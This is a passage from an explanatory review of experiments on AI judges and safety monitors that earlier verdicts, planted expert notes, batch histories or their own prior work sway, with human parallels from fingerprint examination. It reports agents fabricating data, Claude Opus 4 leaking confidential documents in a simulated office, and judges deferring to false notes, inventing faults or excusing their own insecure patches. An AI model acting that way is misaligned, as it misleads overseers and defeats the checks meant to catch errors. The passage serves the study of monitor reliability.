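Brown and colleagues also tried a much weaker note, whose writer claimed no expertise, admitted skimming the work and thought the agent might not have finished. It overturned 8% of correct verdicts overall, or 11% when each combination of judge and task counts equally. The expert's note overturned 26% and 31% on the same two measures. Some of the 8% may be noise, because judges can change a borderline verdict from one run to the next without any note.

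### Who gave the verdict, and in what words

To find out what makes a note persuasive, Brown and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.6 failed attempts and a list of seven or nine possible types of error. Sonnet marked each type as present or absent, first without a note and then with one listing the types of error the agent had supposedly made. The researchers measured the share of types first marked absent that Sonnet marked present with the note. If Sonnet marked two of seven types present at first and two more with the note, the effect was two out of five, or 40%.

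The effect was 80% when the note cited a domain expert, 69% for a reviewer, 54% for an automated checker and 38% for an earlier AI judge. A note with no stated source had an effect of 62%, so an anonymous claim influenced Sonnet more than one attributed to a machine. In a separate comparison, the effect was 62% when a checker found the errors "definitely" present and 22% when it found them "possibly" present.

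Wording made a similar difference. Telling the judge that the errors were present had effects of 46% to 65%, while asking it to check for them had effects of 22% to 24%. A company that passes flags from one AI judge to another might therefore do better to say what needs checking than what the first judge concluded. However, these error types had no answer key, and some of the extra errors Sonnet marked may have been real ones it had missed. The percentages therefore show how much the prompts influenced Sonnet, but not whether they made it less accurate.

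The same note had a larger effect in the judge's main instructions (77%) than as a message at the end of the transcript (43%). An AI judge may therefore give a monitor's verdict more weight if the company puts it in the instructions than if it appears in the transcript.

### False accusations and false clearances

In Brown and colleagues' experiment, a false note overturned correct passes more often than correct fails on four of the five sets of tasks. On web research, for example, it turned 53% of correct passes into fails but only 14% of correct fails into passes. The exception was software bugs, where it changed 21% of correct passes and 36% of correct fails.

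Brown and colleagues suggest that judges may find it harder to reject code when its tests pass. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) is consistent with this. It describes models that looked for security flaws using reports from an analysis program. A false assurance that the code was safe lowered the detection of real flaws by 11 percentage points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. False alarms about repaired code never significantly lowered accuracy, and often raised it, because the models looked for the safeguard reported missing and found it. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, a failing earlier score also had the least effect on code review.

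An accusation about code gives a judge something definite to check. If the accusation is only that some requirements of a research task are unmet, a judge can nearly always find a detail to support it. A false clearance gives the judge less to look for. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, AI judges that look for sabotage in code are more at risk from an earlier "all clear" than from an earlier false alarm, while judges of open-ended work are more likely to condemn it unfairly.

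### How the judges went wrong

For judges that had tools, Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three kinds by comparing each judge's work with and without the note.

In the most common kind of error, which the researchers call over-trust, the judge investigates properly and reaches the right conclusion, then overrides it. In one case, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. Without a note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work with 99% confidence. With a note, attributed to an expert, saying that the agent had failed, the judge ran much the same checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then deferred to the expert and marked the work as failed.

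In the second kind, which they call hallucination, the judge makes something up to justify the new verdict. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then decided the agent had probably worked in the wrong folder, although the judge's own check showed the folder was correct.

The third kind is under-investigation, in which the judge stops as soon as it finds some support for the note. In one case, an agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but had built its own table of 12 invented ones. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. With a note saying the work was complete, the judge never looked at the real tables. It noticed that the agent seemed to have created its own data, but called this a minor concern and rated the work 95%. This comes closest to what safety reviewers fear, because the note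 led the judge to accept fabricated work.

A panel of three AI models classified the flips and attributed 67% of Sonnet's and 75% of Opus's to over-trust. The two open-weight judges' errors were spread more evenly across the three kinds. Three people who checked 97 of the flips without seeing the panel's answers also found over-trust to be the most common kind, at 73%. But they attributed only 9 of the 97 to hallucination, whereas the panel attributed 26, so the panel probably overstates how often judges hallucinated.

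These judges often read contrary evidence correctly but gave it too little weight. Their over-trust therefore differs from the bias in Rabin and Schrag's model, in which the observer misreads such evidence. The judges' written findings contradict their verdicts, so a person could notice the problem by reading both, but not if the company stored only the verdicts.

The Claude judges' flip rates were somewhat higher in runs where they took more investigative steps, while the open-weight judges' flip rates were lower. The judges decided how long to investigate and may have spent longer on difficult cases, where a note would have more influence anyway, so the Claude result doesn't establish that checking makes a judge more deferential.

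### Whether the judges were right to move

The judges didn't know that the notes were false. It may be unfair to call them biased for believing an expert, especially when their own accuracy was only 71% to 76%. Suppose a judge is right 76% of the time, believes that the expert is right 90% of the time, and assumes that their errors are unrelated. When they disagree about whether the work succeeded, the probability that the expert is right is

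$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.24}{0.9 \times 0.24 + 0.1 \times 0.76} \approx 0.74$$

A judge that knew nothing else about the case should therefore side with the expert. But the judge in the database example had counted the records. If its 99% confidence was justified, the probability that the expert was right was only about 8%, and the judge should have kept its verdict. Deferring to an expert makes sense when a judge is unsure, but much less when it has just verified the answer, and it doesn't justify inventing a fault.

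The experiment also made deferring look worse than it would with a real expert. Each note contradicted the judge, so it was right only when the judge was wrong, which for Opus 4.7 was 24% of the time. A real expert would agree with the judge in most cases and would usually be right when they disagreed. The flip rates therefore measure a claimed expert's influence, not how much accuracy a company would lose by showing its judges genuine reviews. Brown and colleagues also used an unusually blunt note to isolate its effect, and real hints may be subtler.

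Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, give a rule for when changing yes-or-no answers improves accuracy. If a model is right a fraction *a* of the time, it must change its wrong answers more than

$$\frac{a}{1-a}$$

times as often as its right ones. At 90% accuracy, that is nine times as often. By this rule, Opus 4.7 needed a ratio of 3.2 in Brown and colleagues' experiment but managed only 1.7, so it lost accuracy. Sonnet 4.6 needed 3.0 and managed 3.1, which is why its accuracy hardly changed. All four judges were likelier to give up a wrong verdict than a right one, so their own evidence had some influence on whether they deferred.

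Some of the corrections were also well founded. Brown and colleagues' panel attributed about a third of them to better investigation. In one case, both versions of a judge found that a website had blocked the page they needed. The version without a note assumed the agent's claim was plausible, while the one with a note found an archived copy of the page and proved the claim false. In such cases, an earlier verdict usefully prompts the judge to look again. The safeguard instructions that Brown and colleagues tested removed many of the helpful changes along with the harmful ones.

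How much a judge defers should also depend on how well it can read the evidence. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI judges that look for money laundering and see a risk score from another program. On real Bitcoin transactions, described only by anonymous measurements, all four judges followed the score every time under the system's normal instructions. That is defensible, because the program was fairly accurate and the judges couldn't interpret the measurements. But when the facts were explicit and the score contradicted them, Llama 3.1 8B, the model normally used in this system, still followed the score in 96% of cases, compared with 16% for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. The instructions told judges to match their verdict to the score, which explains some of this, although Llama 3.1 8B also followed the score in many cases under neutral instructions.

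Even justified trust in a first review is a problem when the second is meant to catch its mistakes. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to check whether answers cited internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, and an entry from an official record. Shah and colleagues had deleted some links from the record so that it wrongly listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The record was right about the other 168 of the 192 test answers, so the judges had good reason to trust it.

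| Judge | Outdated citations caught without the record | Caught with the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Changing the entry to say, truthfully, that no replacement was recorded didn't help. The judges were good at finding these errors without the record, but seeing it made them miss most of the cases that needed a second check. On the remaining cases, a simple program that looked up the record would have been just as accurate.

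### Results on newer models

Most of the judges Kapetanovic and colleagues used date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest judge in Brown and colleagues' study, Opus 4.7, already has a successor. Newer models might handle earlier verdicts better, but the evidence so far is mixed. Shah and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be badly misled, even though both did very well without help.

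Tang and Lin tested four newer models on up to 250 questions about medicine, science and law. Each model answered from an excerpt that contained the evidence, then was told that a specialist assistant disagreed, with no reason given. GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy fell by 8.8 percentage points and Grok-4.5's by 4.8. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever changed its answer and was the only model whose accuracy didn't fall. The models were reconsidering their own answers, not judging someone else's work. The disagreement was also usually wrong, because their first answers were usually right.

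The newer models' answers did depend on how reliable the source was said to be. Grok-4.5 changed 8% of its answers when a specialist disagreed, 4% when the prompt added that the specialist might be wrong, and 12% when the prompt mentioned the specialist's good track record. The title of expert had only a small effect of its own on these models. When Tang and Lin attributed the same argument to an expert instead of an anonymous source, the four models changed 2 percentage points more of their answers on average (95% interval 0.7 to 3.3).

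Verdicts on similar cases can also strongly affect newer models' decisions. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models decided borderline requests for refunds and insurance payments after seeing three past cases almost identical to the request. Changing those cases' recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 54 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and by 31 points for both GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. In a separate test with DeepSeek, the effect was 43 points when the past cases closely resembled the request and 9 points when they resembled a different request under the same policy.

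This is relevant to successive checkpoints, which may behave almost identically on the same test. An AI judge that sees the verdict on the old checkpoint's transcript may copy it, even if the new verdict should depend on the small difference between the transcripts. Yao and colleagues chose requests that were difficult for DeepSeek, so the effect should be smaller on clear cases.

Opus 4.8 barely reacted to disagreement in Tang and Lin's experiment, while Opus 4.7 was the most easily swayed judge in Brown and colleagues' experiment. The experiments are too different to show whether Anthropic made the newer model more resistant. Tang and Lin gave the model a short excerpt and a bare contradiction, whereas Brown and colleagues' judges assessed long pieces of work and were told that an expert had already done so with confidence. Running both models on the same notes and tasks would settle the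 question fairly easily.

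## Experiments on AI judges with earlier cases or their own work in view

An AI judge that scores many items in one conversation can see the earlier ones, even if nobody tells it what another reviewer concluded. Companies often batch items like this because one long conversation costs less than many short ones. They also ask models to check their own work in the same conversation that produced it. Experiments show that both practices change verdicts. Models usually judge their own work more favourably when it is in the conversation. The direction of the effect from earlier cases seems to depend on what the judge can see of them.

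### A run of earlier verdicts

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested judging in batches with 12 models and 84,088 requests. The models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether a piece of code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was a healthy choice. Each question had 21 test items, of which seven were clearly good, seven clearly bad and seven borderline. Each model judged every item ten times in a fresh conversation and ten times after each of several histories. A history contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items with answers, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

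Temkit assembled the histories from a prepared stock, so the earlier answers attributed to the model weren't its own. They were also correct, with bad code rejected and good code approved. The experiment therefore shows how a run of accurate verdicts affects the next one, but not how a judge's mistaken verdicts affect its later ones.

In 15.3% of the 8,387 comparisons, the model's most common answer after a history differed from its most common answer in a fresh conversation. The rate was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Chance explains only a small part of this, because in 88% of the comparisons where Temkit could measure this, the model had given the same answer every time in fresh conversations. Temkit estimates that a company judging 10,000 items would get about 1,500 changed verdicts. This estimate is probably too high for an ordinary batch, since a third of the test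 items were meant to be borderline. But the rate was highest for code review, which is the closest of the three tasks to a safety review.

Five earlier items changed verdicts about as much as fifty did, so a company can't expect to avoid the problem by keeping its batches to ten. Nobody knows whether one or two would be enough, because Temkit didn't test fewer than five.

The effect comes more from having judged other items than from the length of the conversation. Temkit tested this on code review with two small models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, by replacing 50 earlier judgements with 50 factual questions, such as what the capital of France is. The average shift fell from 30 percentage points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama.

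A further test with these two models is less convincing. Temkit put five mostly negative verdicts at the start, at the end or throughout a history of 50 items that was otherwise balanced. The shift was 36 to 39 points each time, which Temkit takes as evidence that the position of one-sided verdicts doesn't matter. However, a fully balanced history of 50 items had shifted the same models by about 38 points on average, so the five one-sided verdicts may have had no effect.

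### Which way the verdicts moved

Temkit's text states that models follow their earlier answers, so a run of "no" makes another "no" more likely. The paper's own formula implies something different. It measures the shift as

$$\text{bias score} = P(\text{target answer after the history}) - P(\text{target answer in a fresh conversation})$$

The target answer is "no" after balanced or mostly negative histories, and "yes" after mostly positive ones. A negative score after a run of "no" answers should therefore mean that "no" became less common, but Temkit describes it as a shift towards "no".

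| History | Average score | Change in "yes" according to the formula | Change in "yes" according to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11 points | −11 points |
| Balanced | −0.101 | +10 points | −10 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5 points | +5 points |

If the formula is right, every kind of history made the judges more approving, and they said "yes" 6 points more often after mostly negative verdicts than after mostly positive ones, which is a contrast effect. If the text is right, they said "yes" 17 points less often after mostly negative verdicts than after mostly positive ones, which is strong assimilation.

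Two other results in the paper support the formula. On the code questions, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B gave "yes" a probability of 13% and 14% respectively in fresh conversations, and this probability rose after both negative and positive histories. GPT-4.1 Nano also rejected five comments, listed in an appendix, all ten times in a fresh conversation but approved them all ten times after mostly negative verdicts. Temkit presents these as cases where the model resisted the history. The study's public code repository, chutapp's *AMEL*, also describes the overall effect as assimilation.

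The published data include every answer, so recounting them could settle the question. Until someone does, the experiment supports only the conclusion that earlier verdicts change later ones.

The overall average of −0.054 doesn't help, because it combines changes in "no" with changes in "yes". If every history made "yes" 10 points more common, the combined score would be only about −0.03. Models are hard to compare for the same reason. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about −0.04, compared with −0.12 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.13 for Llama 3.2 3B, but a score closer to zero doesn't necessarily mean fewer changed verdicts. The data were also incomplete, because Temkit couldn't classify 7% of the answers as "yes" or "no". If those answers all erred in the same direction, they could at worst reduce the overall effect from a Cohen's d of −0.17 to almost nothing.

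Verdicts seem to move most, in either direction, when the model is unsure. Temkit grouped the items by how mixed a model's fresh answers were. The average score was −0.135 (d = −0.36) for the most mixed group and −0.041 (d = −0.15) for items with unanimous answers. The size of the shift, ignoring its direction, also correlated at 0.47 with how mixed the fresh answers were. Some of that correlation is noise, because mixed answers vary more from one set of ten to the next. Still, both measures suggest that a long batch affects borderline cases most, which is where the judge's verdict matters most.

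### Earlier cases as a standard of comparison

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a clear contrast effect in an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*. They had four models score how well short documents answered ten search queries, such as how long a flea lives. People had already graded the documents from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (highly relevant). Each batch began with four or eight documents that were either all graded 3 or all graded 0, followed by four or eight graded 2.

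GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B gave the later documents lower scores after highly relevant ones than after irrelevant ones, at every batch size. Llama 2 70B did the same in the smallest batches, showed no clear difference in the medium ones, and gave slightly higher scores after highly relevant documents in the largest. Chen and colleagues were following up research by Scholer and others, which found that human graders also scored documents higher after seeing poor ones.

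Like the lecture studies that Kravitz and Balzer criticised, the experiment had no control group, so it can't show whether the good documents lowered the later scores or the bad ones raised them. The models also scored the whole batch in one reply, so their earlier scores were in view along with the earlier documents.

In December 2025, Chen, Fang and colleagues tested whether telling a model to imitate a certain personality would reduce the effect. They used GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models on 49 queries with eight types of batch. Imitating a very agreeable person reduced the effect in all eight types for both Llama models but in none for GPT-3.5. They didn't test accuracy, so some personalities may have reduced the effect only by making a judge give nearly every document the same score.

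Yao and colleagues separated the effect of an earlier case's facts from the effect of its verdict. New decisions on refunds and insurance claims moved towards the decisions recorded in earlier cases. But when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was shown past cases without decisions, the facts alone had the opposite effect. It approved borderline requests 26 percentage points less often alongside three cases that deserved approval than alongside three that deserved denial.

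One possible reason is that a request looks weaker beside stronger ones. Suppose a shop guarantees refunds on games played for less than two hours. A customer who played for three hours might seem to have a reasonable case until the judge sees three other customers who stayed under the limit.

The comparison might also have helped DeepSeek detect real weaknesses. To check this, Yao and colleagues asked three people to decide 40 of the requests without seeing any past cases. Approvals fell by 25 points for requests the people approved and by 23 points for those they denied. If the past cases had only made DeepSeek more accurate, approvals should have fallen mainly in the second group. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that much of the shift was bias.

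This could explain why some experiments find assimilation and others contrast. The facts of a past case and its visible verdict push the judge in opposite directions, and the stronger effect determines the result. For DeepSeek, the verdicts had the stronger effect when the past cases closely resembled the request. When the cases resembled a different request, the facts had the stronger effect, at 22 points compared with 9 for the verdicts.

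Temkit's histories contained both bad items and the "no" verdicts on them, and those items didn't closely resemble the one under test. If other judges react as DeepSeek did, the contrast with the bad items would outweigh the influence of the verdicts, and a run of "no" verdicts would make the next "yes" more likely. This fits Temkit's formula better than its text, but the tasks and models were too different to settle which is right.

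Showing an AI judge an old checkpoint's blatant misreports might therefore make the next checkpoint's ambiguous claim look acceptable. Including the verdicts on those misreports could make the judge harsher again, especially if the old and new transcripts are nearly identical. None of these experiments used transcripts of model behaviour, so these predictions still need testing.

### A model that rates its own work

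Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, some from the user and some from the model itself, so the same code can be shown to a judge either as something a user pasted in or as something the judge wrote earlier. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) compared these arrangements in ten models. The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it was in their own turn, although not every model did so on every task.

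In the main test, models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each was to be correct. The software's own tests determined whether each patch was correct. A model rated each patch in a fresh conversation where the user presented it, in answer to a follow-up question after writing it, or in the same reply as the patch.

Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones with a statistic called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning. Pick one patch at random that passes the tests and one that fails. If *r* is the judge's rating, then

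$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{pass}} > r_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r_{\text{pass}} = r_{\text{fail}})$$

A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, its AUROC was 0.99, so it ranked about one pair of patches in a hundred in the wrong order. The AUROC fell to 0.92 (about eight pairs in a hundred) when it rated the patch in answer to a follow-up question, and to 0.89 (about eleven) when it rated the patch in the same reply in which it wrote it.

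Adding one point to every rating would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the patches would stay in the same order. The drop in AUROC therefore shows that GPT-5 became worse at telling good code from bad, as well as more generous. It raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of working ones.

The bias also affected judgements of safety. Khullar and colleagues planted code comments that instructed models to write insecure patches, then kept only the patches where a model had complied. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch appeared in its own turn. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents by email. It rated some of these leaks 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had just committed them. Large changes in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

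Telling a model that it had written the work had little effect. When the insecure patches came from the user, average ratings differed by at most about half a point whether the prompt named the judge, another model or nobody as the author. Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 found almost no favouritism when the judges were told that Claude had written a transcript. If these models behave like the ones that Khullar and colleagues tested, they could pass that test and still be lenient towards work in their own conversation.

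Putting work in the model's own turn doesn't always bias its ratings either. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches presented as its own, its AUROC was still 0.99. When essays on ethical dilemmas from other sources were put in the models' own turns, only three of the ten models rated them more mildly, and seven rated them more harshly. Some bias remained in a set of computer tasks where other authors had written the actions. Khullar and colleagues think that models recognise their own output in some way, but their experiments don't show how. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer didn't consistently reduce the bias.

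A company could easily miss this problem. Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed collection of outputs, many of them from other models or from people, and in this example such a test would give an AUROC of 0.99. The monitor would perform noticeably worse if the company then used it to check the monitor's own work within the same conversation. Running the monitor in a fresh conversation avoids this, at some extra cost.

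The tasks were short and simple, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Khullar and colleagues also had few examples of models doing something seriously harmful without being steered into it. It is therefore uncertain how much the bias would matter in a real session of several hours. The model would have more of its own work in view, but its early work might no longer have much influence.

### A model that sees its first answer

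A judge may also have to reconsider its own verdict, for example when a company brings it new evidence in the same conversation. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied a simple version of this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then gave them a second chance to answer, showing them either their first answer or "xx" in its place.

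Before giving its second answer, the model usually received advice from a fictional model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its own answer hidden. Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions in every condition.

| | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer, all conditions | 13% | 33% |
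| Changed its answer after disagreement | 39% | 85% |

When Gemma could see its first answer and received no advice, it never changed it. Its confidence in that answer was about 21 percentage points too high on average, but almost exactly right when the answer was hidden. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their first answers less often when they could see them.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was simply copying the answer it was shown. They asked it an easy question, which of two numbers was even, and replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma then changed the visible answer 75% of the time, compared with 9% when the visible answer was right, so its responses still depended on the question. Copying could play some part on harder questions, where a mistake is less obvious.

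The bias disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. It then changed the answer 33% of the time, compared with 31% when the answer was hidden. So authorship mattered here, although the words "you wrote this" hardly affected the judges that Khullar and colleagues tested. The two results are compatible, because telling a model that someone else wrote something may stop favouritism even if telling it "you wrote this" isn't enough to cause it. The tasks also differed greatly, since Gemma was reconsidering a one-letter answer and the other models were rating code.

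Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. With its first answer hidden, its confidence fell 2.6 times as much after opposing advice as Bayes' rule would justify, while supporting advice had almost exactly the right effect. For example, if a model has 80% confidence in an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%, assuming their errors are independent. A drop 2.6 times as large would leave its confidence at about 36%, and it would switch to the answer that is less likely to be right.

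Seeing its first answer therefore encourages a model to keep it, while an opposing opinion encourages the model to change it, which may help explain some of the results on outside verdicts. Brown and colleagues compared separate runs of each judge, so the judges apparently couldn't see their earlier verdicts when they read the expert's note, and Claude Opus 4.7 abandoned many correct verdicts. Tang and Lin's models were reconsidering answers they had just given, and most of them changed few. The models and tasks also differed, so this is only a possible explanation, but running the same judge with and without its first verdict in view would be an easy way to test it.

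In a revision loop, the two effects could lead an AI judge to overlook reasons to change its first verdict when working alone, but to change it too easily when someone else objects. Gemma's task had no evidence to reread, however, and a judge with a transcript or a test log might do better.

*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* reports similar favouritism in a wider range of models. It tested 19 models on tasks adapted from psychology experiments and found that they may describe or rate options in ways that support their own earlier choices.

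### How similar these effects are to human ones

People also tend to support their own choices. Kumaran and colleagues describe an experiment in which people decided which of two directions a field of dots was moving in, then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards their first decision. One explanation is that people commit to a decision and stop considering the alternatives, which saves effort and keeps their behaviour consistent. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models may use a similar strategy, but their experiments on models measured only answers and confidence, and different processes could produce the same pattern.

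Gemma's response to disagreement is one clear difference, because it was nearly the opposite of what confirmation bias would predict. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have taught models to defer to others, but this is a guess, because they didn't compare models with and without that training.

The gymnastics judges relied on memory, whereas an AI judge has the exact text of the earlier case until the conversation ends. The earlier case's influence should therefore be easier to remove from an AI judge, but the judge can still misuse the text until then.

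Motives are harder to compare. A human reviewer may have a reputation to protect, but the models that excused their own insecure code had nothing similar at stake. Khullar and colleagues point instead to training that makes models behave like a single consistent agent, while Chen and colleagues think models may pick up biases from text that people wrote. Either explanation could be true, but the experiments weren't designed to test them.

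The size of the effects is also hard to compare with human bias, because Temkit didn't give people the same items and histories. A human reviewer might change more or fewer than 15.3% of verdicts after a long batch.

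## Records of real review work: fingerprints, mammograms and AI models

Fingerprint examiners routinely check one another's verdicts, and so do the specialists who read mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. Their mistakes can jail an innocent person or leave a cancer untreated, so they have more reason to be careful than most of the volunteers in the experiments. Knowing an earlier verdict still seems to influence them, and the harm ranges from a barely measurable loss of accuracy to a wrongful arrest.

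### The Madrid fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked for help through Interpol. The FBI matched the print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and arrested him in May. About two weeks later, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. A court released Mayfield, and the FBI withdrew its match. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General then investigated the error and reported its findings in *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* (2006).

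A computer search of the FBI's records had produced 20 candidates, with Mayfield's print ranked fourth. Examiners compare prints by the points where ridges end or split, and ten points in the Madrid print matched the positions of points on both Mayfield's and Daoud's fingers. Such a close resemblance between two people is extremely rare, and the Office of the Inspector General considers it a major cause of the mistake. But Terry Green, the FBI's examiner, reported 15 matching points, and the other five matched nothing on Daoud's finger.

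Green had marked seven points on the Madrid print for the computer search before he saw Mayfield's print. Afterwards he changed the type or position of five of them, which made the Madrid print look more like Mayfield's. Daoud's prints later showed that Green's original reading had been right for four of those five. Five other points, none of them among the original seven, were false, and all were in blurred or ambiguous areas. The Inspector General's office concluded that Green's reasoning was circular because he had used Mayfield's print to decide what the Madrid print showed.

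This is a clear case of assimilation, although a suspect's print, rather than an earlier verdict, influenced Green's second reading. It is unusually well documented because the computer search had preserved his first reading. FBI rules didn't require examiners to record what they saw before a comparison, and Green told investigators that he normally ignored his earlier coding at that stage.

### Three more experts who agreed

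John Massey, a retired examiner working on contract, verified the match knowing that Green had already made it. Wieners, a unit chief, then reviewed their results and agreed. He told investigators that his knowledge of their conclusions had biased him, because he thought highly of both examiners. However, he wasn't acting as a formal verifier and hadn't done a complete examination.

The FBI convened a panel of seven fingerprint experts, and several of them thought that knowing Green's conclusion had tainted both reviews. But the Office of the Inspector General didn't find enough evidence that the verification procedure had contributed to the error. Massey had declined to be interviewed and left no notes, but other witnesses described him as a careful examiner who wouldn't let a colleague's opinion sway him. The office also gave weight to the fact that Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert,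 had agreed with the FBI without any pressure from its laboratory.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Moses didn't work for the FBI, but his task was to review its identification, so he knew its conclusion. His agreement shows that the mistake could happen without workplace pressure, but not whether knowing the verdict made a difference, because nobody reached the same conclusion without knowing it. All four experts also saw the same misleading resemblance, so they might have made the same mistake independently.

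The laboratory had a chance to correct the error before the arrest. On 13 April, the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Two days later, without finding out why, the laboratory said it was "absolutely confident" in the match. Green and Wieners looked at the prints again, but the laboratory didn't ask an examiner who hadn't yet taken a position to review them.

By then, the examiners also knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical and caught the error if the suspect had not had that background. The Inspector General's office thinks this information probably contributed to the failure to reconsider, but that the laboratory's overconfidence and the resemblance between the prints mattered more.

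When the FBI withdrew the match, it declared the Madrid print unusable, but a few weeks later it identified Daoud from the same print. The Office of the Inspector General describes the first verdict as an intermediate step by examiners who were under great pressure and hadn't fully accepted that the laboratory could have named the wrong person. An AI company that has publicly called a model honest might similarly be quicker to call new evidence inconclusive than to admit it was wrong.

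### Examiners who judged the same prints twice

For *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested five examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year but didn't know when. A colleague gave each of them a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. It was actually a pair that the same examiner had judged to be a match about five years earlier, in a real investigation.

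The examiners were told to ignore the story and judge only the prints. Three now said the prints didn't match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one repeated the original verdict. Two other experts who hadn't heard the story confirmed that all five pairs matched.

If the story had been true, "no match" would have been the right answer. But like Sikorski and Gebharter's fingerprint examiner, these experts were supposed to report only what the prints showed.

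The experiment had only five examiners, so the 95% interval for the share who would change their verdict runs from about 28% to 99%. It also had no control group, so it can't show how many would have changed their verdict without the story.

*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) provides a rough baseline for how often examiners repeat their own decisions. The researchers retested 72 examiners on 25 pairs of prints each, about seven months after a first test, without telling them they had seen the prints before or giving them any misleading context. In a random sample of pairs that really matched, examiners repeated 236 of their 265 original identifications (89%). Of the other 29, 20 ended without a conclusion and 9 became false exclusions, in which the examiner wrongly decided that the prints came from different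 fingers.

If each of the five examiners in the Mayfield test had an 11% chance of changing their verdict even without the story, the chance that four or more would do so was about 0.07%. The chance of four or more changing rises to about 3.5% if their fingerprint pairs were as hard as those that Ulery and colleagues' examiners called difficult. The story therefore probably affected them, but how much is very uncertain.

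Dror and colleagues argue that their result would matter even if they had tested ten times as many experts and none of the others had changed their verdict, because about 10% would still have been susceptible. In the retest, about the same share of examiners changed an identification without any misleading story, which undermines this argument.

Verdicts on difficult pairs were much less stable, and different examiners agreed with each other less often than with their own earlier verdicts:

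| Original verdict | Same examiner repeated it | Another examiner agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Identification, easy or medium | 92% | 85% |
| Identification, difficult | 69% | 55% |
| Exclusion, easy or medium | 88% | 77% |
| Exclusion, difficult | 70% | 50% |

These figures cast doubt on the FBI's old verification procedure. Wieners said that since becoming unit chief in 2001 he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. Disagreements should be rarer in casework than in the study by Ulery and colleagues, because the study deliberately used hard pairs and examiners doing casework can discuss their doubts before they commit themselves. But independent verifiers would probably still have disagreed at least occasionally, so the complete absence of disputes suggests that many second opinions weren't independent.

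Given the results of the same test, it looks unusual that four experts agreed on Mayfield. Examiners in the first round made six false identifications, and no two examiners made the same one. When examiners were retested on four of the six, none repeated the error. So either the Madrid print was exceptionally misleading, or the later experts relied on the earlier ones, or both.

False exclusions were more persistent. Examiners repeated 30% of them on the retest, while Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have made the same error 19% of the time. The difference arose partly because a few error-prone examiners made a disproportionate share of the errors. The retest also produced new false exclusions, and the overall rate didn't change significantly. Replacing the first verdict with the second would have gained nothing, so the benefit of a second look comes from investigating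 the cases where the two disagree.

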